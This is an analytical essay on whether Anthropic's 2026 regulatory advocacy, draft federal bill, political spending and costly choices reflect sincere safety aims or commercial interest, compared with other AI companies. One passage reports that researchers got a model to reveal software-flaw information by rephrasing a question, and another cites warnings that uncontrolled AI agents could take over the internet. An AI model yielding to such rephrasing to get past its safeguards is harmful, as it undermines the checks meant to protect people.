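AI changes quickly, so a safety law is likely to need updating. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department must issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. The department can also raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that determine which companies the Act covers, which would exempt more developers, but it can't lower them.

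Anthropic's draft would not let the department set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe. Hashim calls this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. The draft would also override state laws on the same subjects, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The draft bill would override state laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which Anthropic had supported. In June the company had asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. The draft would replace Illinois's independent audits, for example, with checks by evaluators who certify themselves.

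The FRONTIER Act would override the same state laws. Preemption was part of a political bargain, since Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept it before he persuaded Trahan, according to LawAI. But Anthropic's draft would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

### Which bill would bind Anthropic more

The FRONTIER Act would restrict Anthropic more than the company's own draft would. Anthropic's evaluators would have to satisfy the government as well as Anthropic, and officials could take a model off the market before a judge had heard the case. The department could also make the requirements stricter without waiting for Congress. Under its own draft, Anthropic would have to meet some stronger security rules but would face less risk of losing a product.

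The usual regulatory capture argument does not fit the draft well, because OpenAI and Google would get the same protection from government orders as Anthropic. Licensing evaluators and blocking dangerous models would have raised everyone's costs, but Anthropic proposed weak versions of both. A company trying to raise its rivals' costs could easily have endorsed the stricter bill already before Congress.

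Medium-sized competitors are a partial exception. A developer that earns $800 million and spends $2 billion on AI each year would earn $2.4 billion and spend $6 billion over three years, so the FRONTIER Act would classify it as large but not very large. It would have to publish documents and pay for a yearly audit, but it would not need a licensed evaluator to assess it continuously. Anthropic's June framework would require independent evaluation of the same company. If the October draft follows the framework on coverage, as the spokesperson's statement implies, it would treat that company more like Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act would.

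This difference could help Anthropic against such a competitor, though only slightly if the evaluations cost little. The draft's main benefit to Anthropic is protection from the government. That resembles what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that bind it. The draft shows what Anthropic was asking for, but it can't show capture because Congress has not passed it.

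### Anthropic's defence and its change of position

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics a few days after the leak. He said that lawmakers had wanted to see how the June framework might look as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to become law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

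Cimino said any preemption of state law should be "narrow, even scalpel-like". He promised to revise the wording so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He added that some members of Congress would not support a bill unless it limited regulation at the state or federal level. He pointed out that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and kept companies liable under state common law.

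Cimino defended the courts' role as a protection against abuse and compared it to how the government handles urgent workplace and chemical hazards. But he conceded that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the harm threshold.

Mowshowitz rejected the comparison with workplace hazards, arguing that society can recover from those but perhaps not from losing control of an advanced AI. He would let the government take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which makes it harder to build a case for a judge.

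In early December, Amodei went further than Cimino. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI"踩刹车* (2026) reproduces a post in which he replied to a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. Amodei admitted that the company should not have made the document look like a complete bill, and that its preemption clause was too broad. He denied that Anthropic had given up on stricter regulation, and said it would support mandatory testing and audits, as well as rules that could delay or stop a release when the risk was serious. He added that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to be stricter.

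These later statements are weaker evidence of what Anthropic wants than the draft, because the company made them under public pressure. But the draft may also understate what Anthropic wants, since a company negotiating with Congress may ask for less in the hope of getting something passed. Amodei gave roughly this explanation for Anthropic's past conduct, saying it had sought the strictest rules that were politically realistic.

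That would explain some compromise, but not why Anthropic asked for less than the FRONTIER Act, which already had a Republican as its lead sponsor. The Senate may have been harder to persuade. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources thought only a bill from Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune had a chance before 2027. Cruz and Thune are Republicans, and Thune leads the Senate.

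In October, disagreements with Anthropic put that agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk (2026). If so, Anthropic had enough influence to delay a bill from some of the most powerful people in Congress. The headline leaves out what the disagreements were about. If Anthropic was holding out for stronger safeguards, the episode would support its defence, but resistance to them would support Hashim's view that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety.

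### Fear of a hostile administration

Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's desire to protect itself after being "targeted by a capricious executive branch". Anthropic had good reason to worry, because officials close to President Trump had attacked it in public and the export-control directive of summer 2026 had forced two of its models offline. Anthropic wrote afterwards that the government should block models only through a fair and transparent process.

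A company could sincerely want strong regulation and still not trust this administration to carry it out. Under the FRONTIER Act, a political appointee could stop a model for up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. An official who disliked Anthropic could refuse licences to evaluators who judged it fairly, or write requirements that suited a competitor. Fear of abuse is therefore a plausible reason for the draft to rely on courts, and some reason for it to limit licensing and new rules.

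Other parts of the draft are harder to explain as protection against political abuse. The judge owes no deference to the independent evaluators either, although they don't work for the government and Anthropic could choose its own. The draft also prevents state courts and legislatures from suspending a model, which wouldn't restrain Trump's officials. And a judge could guard against political abuse just as well if the law also required the judge to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model in use.

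*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. But Cimino said the bill would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If he is right, the administration could still do what it did in the summer.

The FRONTIER Act might protect Anthropic better against improvised government orders. It forbids even the President to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through the Act's procedure, and it lets the developer sue over a violation. An administration could still get around this by giving a different reason. But a company worried mainly about such orders would have had some reason to like the stricter bill.

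The timing also suggests that fear is not a complete explanation. Before Trump's return, Anthropic had already proposed that California's SB 1047 rely more on deterrence and less on enforcement before harm occurred. Between October and December 2026, Anthropic moved towards stricter rules. The administration was the same, but safety advocates had criticised the draft and Democrats had won control of Congress.

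Fear of the administration probably explains part of the draft, especially the role it gives to judges. But a company that simply wanted to avoid interference from any government would also have asked for those protections, and would have had more reason than one afraid of this administration to include the limits on states. Both explanations fit Mowshowitz's reading that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone.

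### Money spent on elections and lobbying

In February 2026 Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First, a political group that supports congressional candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) describes Public First as an opponent of Leading the Future, a better-funded political committee that wants lighter regulation.

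The donation is large for a political campaign but is only about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At a profit of 40 cents on each extra dollar of sales, it would pay for itself if it led to a law that brought in $50 million of new business. Someone who believed that AI might kill millions of people would also think it cheap, so the size of the donation is weak evidence of the motive.

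The choice of recipient is slightly more informative. Candidates who want strong safety rules are more likely to support the FRONTIER Act than the weaker draft Anthropic was circulating later that year, so Anthropic was helping to elect people who might regulate it more strictly than it had proposed. But Anthropic may also have expected these candidates to listen to it because it had supported their side, and a donation does not show what its lobbyists said to those who won.

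The federal Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies to report every quarter how much they spent on lobbying, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to say which side they took or how much they spent on each bill, so a report that listed the FRONTIER Act would look the same whether Anthropic had tried to pass, weaken or replace it.

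The spending totals also don't measure influence. A company can spend heavily on a bill that fails, or change one by sending a few pages of text to the right office. Anthropic's draft would have cost almost nothing to write compared with the donation to Public First, but it is much better evidence of what the company wanted. Politico's sources were therefore more useful for judging the capture thesis than any spending record.

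### Slowing the whole industry

A month before the leak, Amodei had proposed much more ambitious measures than the draft bill contained. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he warned that without restraint, AI agents outside human control might take over the internet within six months. According to 陈, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the leading developers sign a common safety code, and getting governments to agree on international rules. Cimino later said these ideas were too new to appear in the draft bill.

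Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November in an essay that proposed five principles for legislation and argued that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that Democrats were about to take control of Congress. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

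Amodei listed the five measures again in his December post:

- Companies would assess the risks of their models internally.
- Outsiders would test and audit advanced models, and the law would make this compulsory.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would observe waiting periods that slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.
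- Safety problems could delay or stop further progress until a company had dealt with them.

The waiting periods are the most unusual of these. A developer normally uses its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so each generation can speed up the development of its successor. A compulsory wait would give companies and regulators time to test a model before the developer used it to build the next one.

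Unlike testing, a coordinated slowdown could amount to a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Companies in an ordinary cartel restrict sales to raise prices. AI developers that agreed to release models less often could spend less on training and sell each existing model for longer. Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, so the company could gain a great deal from such an agreement.

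Suppose two leading developers each earn $2 billion a year while racing each other, and would each earn $6 billion if both slowed down. If only one slowed down, it would earn nothing and the other would earn $9 billion. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so neither will slow down alone, although both would profit from a binding agreement to slow down. Two developers that cared only about lowering the risk of disaster could be in the same position. Asking everyone to slow down together is therefore consistent with either a profit motive or a safety motive.

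Sam Altman of OpenAI criticised this kind of conditional promise at a conference three days after the September essay. 陈 reports that Altman said some companies seemed willing to slow down or act responsibly only if their rivals did, and called that logic dangerous. It would be dangerous if a company used its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to ignore a danger in its own model. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful competitors without making the world much safer. At the same event, Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the choice between speed and safety a false one. In his view, a developer unsure of a model should go back and fix it, while the industry moves as fast as it can.

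The legal risk depends on who imposes the delay. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output, and good intentions are not a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A code in which the leading developers promised each other to slow down might therefore need an exemption from Congress. If Congress imposed a waiting period, the companies would only be obeying the law, and they may lawfully lobby for one even if it hurts their rivals.

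A law would solve the antitrust problem, but whether it benefited Anthropic would depend largely on which developers had to wait. Suppose a leading developer is four months ahead of a follower, and both take four months to build each new generation of models. If both must wait an extra month per generation, the follower stays four months behind indefinitely, and customers who want the best model have less reason to leave the leader. If only the leader has to wait, the follower gains a month with each generation and catches up after four generations.

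A waiting period for only the most capable models would help the leaders' challengers, so it would be strange for a cartel of leaders to want one. It would also help Chinese developers if they ignored it, which gives Anthropic another reason to combine slower development at home with export controls. A rule that made every developer wait, however far behind, would protect the leaders much more but would be harder to justify on safety grounds.

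## Costs Anthropic has borne and what it tells investors

A choice that loses money is better evidence of a company's sincerity than draft bills or public appeals, which cost little. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

### What makes a cost informative

A costly signal is an action that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would be unlikely to pay its price. A loss works as a signal only if the company expected it, could have avoided it, and did not expect to recover it in some other way. A company interested only in profit will accept a loss whenever:

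expected gain elsewhere ≥ expected loss

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company turns down a contract that would have earned it $100 million. If it had signed, 50 researchers would have resigned in protest, and replacing them would have cost $3 million each. Refusing saved the company $150 million, more than the contract would have earned, so a company that cared only about profit would also have refused. Outsiders would see the lost contract but wouldn't know that the refusal had prevented resignations.

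The company's motives should be judged by what it expected when it decided. A refusal that looked ruinous at the time is good evidence of motive even if business later boomed.

Amodei's own account of Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", makes it hard to find a cost that brings the company no benefit. He writes that when recruits tell other employers they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those employers soon take an interest in it too, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, responsible conduct earns back part of its cost, and a profit-seeking company would adopt some of it. He could still be sincere, because someone who wanted the whole industry to behave better would also try to make good behaviour profitable.

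Anthropic also has more reason to publicise the costs it accepts than the costs it avoids, so a list of its sacrifices will look better than its full record. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) answers Amodei's claim by saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

Four episodes have been expensive enough to test:

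| Episode | Did Anthropic expect the cost? | Could it have avoided it? | Possible return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of Chinese-owned customers, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Goodwill in Washington, less copying of Claude |
| Pentagon dispute, from February 2026 | Yes, after a threat | Yes | Loyalty of staff and some customers |
| Restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Only as a risk | No | None obvious |
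| Training delay, from November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Staff, reputation, spare computing power |

### Refusing Chinese-owned customers

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country, such as Singapore, could still buy it. That month Anthropic stopped serving any company majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever it operated, though no law required it to. Amodei later estimated that this cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue.

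In his October 2025 statement, Amodei wrote that there were "risks we will not take, even if they would make money". He also gave the company's run rate as $7 billion, up from $1 billion nine months earlier. If the refusal cost $300 million a year in sales, that was about 4% of the run rate. At a 40% profit margin, the lost profit would be $120 million a year. The run rate was growing by about $670 million a month, so Anthropic would have replaced the lost sales in about two weeks. If it was short of computing power, it could also have sold the freed capacity to other customers and lost even less.

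Even so, a company that wanted only to maximise sales would not normally turn away 4% of them. Anthropic knew about the loss in advance and accepted it voluntarily. If it hoped to gain the administration's goodwill, it was disappointed when Sacks accused it of regulatory capture less than six weeks later.

The commercial explanation is that preventing distillation of Claude was worth more to Anthropic than the sales it refused. Some of the Chinese parent companies build models that compete with Claude, and a subsidiary could have used its account to collect Claude's answers for them to train on. The protection was incomplete, because Chinese laboratories later reached Claude through resellers. Those resellers presumably paid for many of their requests, so Anthropic may also have kept some of the revenue.

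Anthropic may also have expected to lose these customers anyway. If it did, refusing them gave up only the revenue it would have earned before a ban. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the US government might restrict sales to customers linked to China. According to the prospectus, Anthropic also concluded, in the same month as the refusal, that a hacking group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Any software company would want to avoid further incidents of that kind.

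The refusal is better evidence that Anthropic worries about Chinese power than that it supports American safety laws for the reasons it gives.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, gave Anthropic an ultimatum. If it kept its restrictions on the military use of Claude, it would lose a $200 million contract and might be labelled a "supply-chain risk", a term the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

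Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War (the administration's name for the Pentagon) applied the label. By June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other suppliers, Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*.

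The courts have disagreed about the label. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. These rulings affect how long the dispute will cost Anthropic money, but they concern the government's motives and powers, so they don't help establish Anthropic's own motives.

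Of the four episodes, this one best fits the idea of a costly signal. Hegseth had spelled out the penalty, and Anthropic could have avoided it by agreeing. The contract was worth only about 2% of the $9 billion run rate that Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* gives for the end of 2025. The label put much more revenue at risk, because companies that sell to the military might have had to drop Claude too. If such companies supplied 10% of Anthropic's revenue (a hypothetical share), Anthropic was risking $900 million a year.

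Anthropic's revenue run rate still passed $65 billion by July. Much of the growth came from Claude Code, and nobody has shown how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute, so the figure doesn't establish that the refusal cost nothing or was even good marketing. Anthropic's executives also couldn't have known in February that revenue would grow this much.

Some investors in Anthropic seem to have thought its dispute with the Pentagon was bad for business. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology publication The Information, describes investors who complained that Amodei ignored experienced advisers even on threats as serious as this dispute. One said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Investors would have had little reason to complain if the dispute had been a profitable publicity stunt, though they may have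 objected more to how Amodei handled it than to the refusal itself.

The best commercial explanation is staff retention. Many of Anthropic's researchers joined because of its stated principles, and losing a few dozen of them to competitors could have done more damage than losing a $200 million contract. Some foreign businesses may also prefer a supplier that resists its own government. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggests that the military ban might attract some investors and deter others. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the courts ruled, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

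The refusal makes it more believable that Anthropic's leaders will risk money for a principle. But the principle concerned surveillance and weapons, and the refusal didn't raise any competitor's costs. It also gave other AI developers a chance to take over the military's business. A company could behave this way and still choose which safety laws to support based on their effect on rivals. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for Amodei's general honesty than for his explanation of any particular law.

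### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic had no practical way to separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

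Roytburg cites media reports that the trigger came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers found they could get Fable 5 to reveal information about software flaws by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that competing models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code.

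Anthropic did not choose this cost, so the loss can't be evidence of its motives. The loss was probably also smaller than it looked. If the two models had supplied a fifth of sales (an invented share) at an annual run rate of $65 billion, three weeks offline would have cost $750 million in revenue. But the models were only days old, and customers could go back to earlier versions of Claude. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after its share offering. After the government lifted the ban, FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion towards $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion.

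Anthropic's advocacy may have made the restrictions more likely. The company had spent years telling officials that advanced AI was a matter of national security and that export controls were the right way to keep chips from China. That made it awkward for the company to object when officials applied export controls to a model. Anthropic had also described its Mythos models as so good at finding software flaws that it offered them only to selected organisations. Masnick (2026) notes in Techdirt that it then presented Fable 5 to the public as a model of the same class with extra safeguards. An official who believed this description had good reason to worry when told that the safeguards had failed.

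The Fudan analysis concludes that a company which ties itself closely to national strategy may have to bear the losses when the state expands its controls, but it offers no evidence that Anthropic's arguments influenced the officials who wrote the order. The Commerce Department already had the legal power to control technology exports, and an administration in open conflict with Anthropic had its own reasons to be harsh. Amodei published his essay calling for government power to block dangerous models only the day before the order, too late to have had much effect. The order also lacked the safeguards he had proposed.

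Anthropic's warnings about its own models probably raised the risk of restrictions more than its support for chip controls did. Amazon's report would have caused less alarm if Anthropic had described the model as ordinary.

A company that calls its product dangerous should expect that the government might believe it, so Anthropic's warnings carried a financial risk. If Anthropic had foreseen a 5% chance of losing $750 million, the expected cost would have been $37.5 million, which is small compared with the value of the attention the warnings brought. Masnick thinks Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was somewhere between extraordinary marketing and appropriate caution.

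Anthropic kept supporting chip controls after this experience. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former senior official in charge of US export controls, explains what the company stood to lose. Overly strict controls cut off sales that pay for new products and push buyers towards foreign alternatives. In November Amodei was still asking the United States to keep its export controls while it sought cooperation with China on safety. This consistency is weak evidence of conviction. Chip controls restrict Anthropic's Chinese competitors, while model controls restrict its own sales, so a purely commercial company would also want the first and oppose the second.

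### The training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it follows human intentions and values. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the delay would continue if progress by January was too slow.

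*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. It had moved dozens of others in previous months. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the new model would raise sales by 10% (an invented figure) and its release slipped by six weeks, Anthropic would lose about $930 million in revenue at its October run rate, a risk it took voluntarily.

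But the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) adds that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued the rest of its research. Better methods found in December can make the January training run more productive and recover much of the lost time.

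The group expected a larger effect from the 14-day wait. It estimated that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Anthropic has so far promised only a trial of the wait.

These estimates measure the benefit to safety, not the cost to Anthropic. A delay could lose the company a billion dollars and still make the world only slightly safer. But the two are connected, because if Anthropic's research continues and its capabilities arrive only days late, its later products may also be only days late, and the loss would then be far below $930 million.

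The delay could be a small sacrifice for other reasons too. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle on a fake pause announced so publicly. Outsiders can't see the company's training schedule, but the independent evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could check whether it postponed a planned run.

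Anthropic had also been paying high prices for short-term computing power, so postponing a large training run may free capacity for paying customers and reduce the need to rent more.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) reports that the rise added $190 billion to the company's market value. If the delay caused even 1% of that increase, it gained shareholders $1.9 billion, about twice the revenue that a full six-week slip might cost.

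Nobody knows how much of the rise was due to the delay. The Korean report suggests that greater trust in the company played a part, but also that some investors were looking for a bargain, since the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before. Other AI shares also rose that day. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic could use AI to break encryption, which may have convinced investors that its unreleased models were stronger than they had thought. Anthropic also had no obvious reason to expect a rise, since a company's shares usually fall on news that its next product will be late.

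A better commercial explanation is pressure from people who care about AI safety. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the preceding months. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that the company was not a safe AI laboratory, and on the first day of trading more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Anthropic depends on its safety reputation to recruit and keep researchers, so it had reason to respond. It may also have responded because it thought the critics were right.

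Anthropic can also end the delay whenever it likes. In February 2026 it had dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's commitment to pause development under certain conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the company raised $30 billion that month. A binding promise to stop would have been a more costly signal than a pause whose length the company decides.

On the other hand, Anthropic's delay of its next model went beyond what it had told investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October prospectus that the company would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. He also took it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed at this. A month later, Anthropic delayed the model on its own and added a short wait to its use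 of AI to build better AI.

### What Anthropic tells investors

The State of AI observes that talk of existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic for five years, and was commercially useful because it distinguished the company from its competitors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, on 26 October. Under American securities law, investors can sue over important false statements or omissions in such a document, so the same warnings carry legal liability there.

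Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. They include a warning, very unusual for a share offering, that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic's statements closely, thought the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

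His reading casts some doubt on the claim in the Fudan analysis that Amodei's warnings helped to build investors' confidence before the share offering. If the warnings were mainly for investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to emphasize its willingness to pay for safety in the prospectus. It may have expected investors to prefer an ordinary company, but in that case its warnings elsewhere were not mainly aimed at them. Lawyers' caution could also explain the prospectus's muted tone.

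According to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic told investors that its positions on regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It said it might face investigations or stricter enforcement than similar rivals, and might do worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. It nonetheless expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

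This passage helps in judging what Anthropic does next because, after October 2026, nobody can argue that the company failed to foresee the political harm from its advocacy. Anthropic can still choose whether to accept that harm, so later advocacy will meet two of the three conditions for a costly signal. Whether the advocacy brings other benefits that offset the harm will remain uncertain.

Zhou reports a warning that strict rules in the United States and other Western countries could let companies in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. If Anthropic believes this, the domestic testing law it supports could make it lose business to Chinese developers, which is evidence against a simple version of the capture thesis. But the same worry would also give it a commercial reason to want chip controls.

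Anthropic told investors that chip controls are a risk to its own supply. It said American restrictions had already affected how chipmakers divide their output around the world, and that further changes could alter the price and terms on which it gets computing power. It also warned that a conflict over Taiwan could disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years.

In the passage on distillation, Anthropic comes closest to admitting a commercial interest in a policy it supports. It warned that competitors who copy its models could erode what makes them distinctive and sell similar products more cheaply. It also mentioned missing safeguards and national security, and Zhou's summary contains no statement that Anthropic supports a law against distillation to protect its revenue.

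In the passages about regulation that Nolan, Stanciuc and Zhou describe, Anthropic presents it as a burden or a danger, never as an advantage over competitors. But those passages come mainly from the risk factors. If Anthropic told investors that its safety experience would help it under stricter laws, it would more naturally do so in the description of its business.

Risk factors couldn't settle the question in any case, because companies write them to list what might go wrong. A company may be sued for leaving out a serious danger that later materialises, but there is almost no legal risk in leaving out a benefit, so lawyers include every plausible harm. A company that planned to burden its rivals through regulation would also avoid writing this down, since political opponents and competition authorities would read it.

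Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sincere company would leave any mention of a regulatory advantage out of its prospectus 99% of the time, and a strategic company 95% of the time. If the prospectus doesn't mention one, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04 in favour of sincerity, which is very weak evidence. If it did mention one, the ratio would be 0.05 / 0.01, or five to one in favour of strategy.

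According to The Information's report, as translated by 凤凰网, a director proposed a campaign to improve Anthropic's image at a closed meeting with investors and advisers early in 2026. The campaign would have promoted the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that older technology companies had done this but that the present issue was closer to a matter of human survival. His private answer matched his public warnings and went against advice meant to help the business. But he was speaking to investors about advertising, so his answer isn't evidence of what Anthropic's executives say to each other about how a law would affect their competitors.

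## Comparison with other companies and with Anthropic's earlier positions

OpenAI makes money in much the same way as Anthropic, by selling access to closed frontier models. But it opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, and did not begin asking for stricter rules until 2026. If this business model explained Anthropic's advocacy, OpenAI should have wanted similar laws at about the same time.

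### Where the other companies stand

The table lists documented positions up to December 2026. It includes Leading the Future, a political group funded in part by OpenAI's president. A dash means a position is not well documented.

| Company or group | State AI safety laws | EU code of practice | Federal preemption | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Supported SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Signed | Only with a strong federal law, though its October draft went further | Wants them tighter |
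| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53; supported all three laws by September 2026 | Signed, after lobbying to weaken it | Long wanted it; now wants state laws to grow into a national standard | In 2025 wanted China shut out but more other countries let in |
| Google | Opposed SB 1047 | Signed | No explicit position in its 2026 proposal | No comment on the GAIN AI Act |
| Microsoft | — | Signed | Its president has criticised the current patchwork of rules | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
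| Amazon | — | Signed | — | Backed the GAIN AI Act |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047; funded political groups against state AI rules | Refused | — | No comment on the GAIN AI Act |
| xAI | Musk supported SB 1047 | Signed only the safety and security chapter | — | — |
| Nvidia | — | — | Huang has called for a single federal standard | Has mostly opposed them |
| Leading the Future | Spent heavily against a co-author of the RAISE Act | — | Wants it | — |

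Commercial interest predicts Nvidia's position on chip export controls very well, since every new restriction reduces its sales. It also predicts Microsoft's and Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act. Both companies buy huge numbers of chips, and the bill would have put them ahead of Chinese buyers.

Meta's position on testing also fits its interests. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers. It reports that Meta rejects government review before release, arguing that America could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month", and that Meta's statement does not mention outside audits. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, and developers that do this have the most to lose from testing before release.

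But commercial interest predicts several other positions poorly. OpenAI and Google signed the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights, although open models compete with the closed ones they sell. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, even though it would probably have applied to his company xAI.

The developers of closed models also disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. Anthropic has publicly proposed giving it that power. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's main testing body but has not addressed whether CAISI could halt a model. Google proposes an industry-funded organisation under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models before a major release. The organisation's yearly audits would at first check mainly whether a company had followed its own procedures. Microsoft proposed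 licences for advanced models in a 2023 paper, which may no longer reflect its views.

If these companies had all chosen the rules that best protected closed models from competition, they would probably have chosen more similar rules. But the differences are smaller than they look, because Anthropic's October draft made its blocking power very hard to use.

### A bill that would have protected both companies

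OpenAI and Anthropic split most clearly in April 2026 over Illinois bill SB 3444, which would have let AI developers avoid liability if their models caused catastrophic harm. Both companies stood to gain from that protection. According to PPC Land, OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The bill also required developers to publish safety plans, so OpenAI could have liked that part and not the shield, but the shield was a conspicuous part of the bill.

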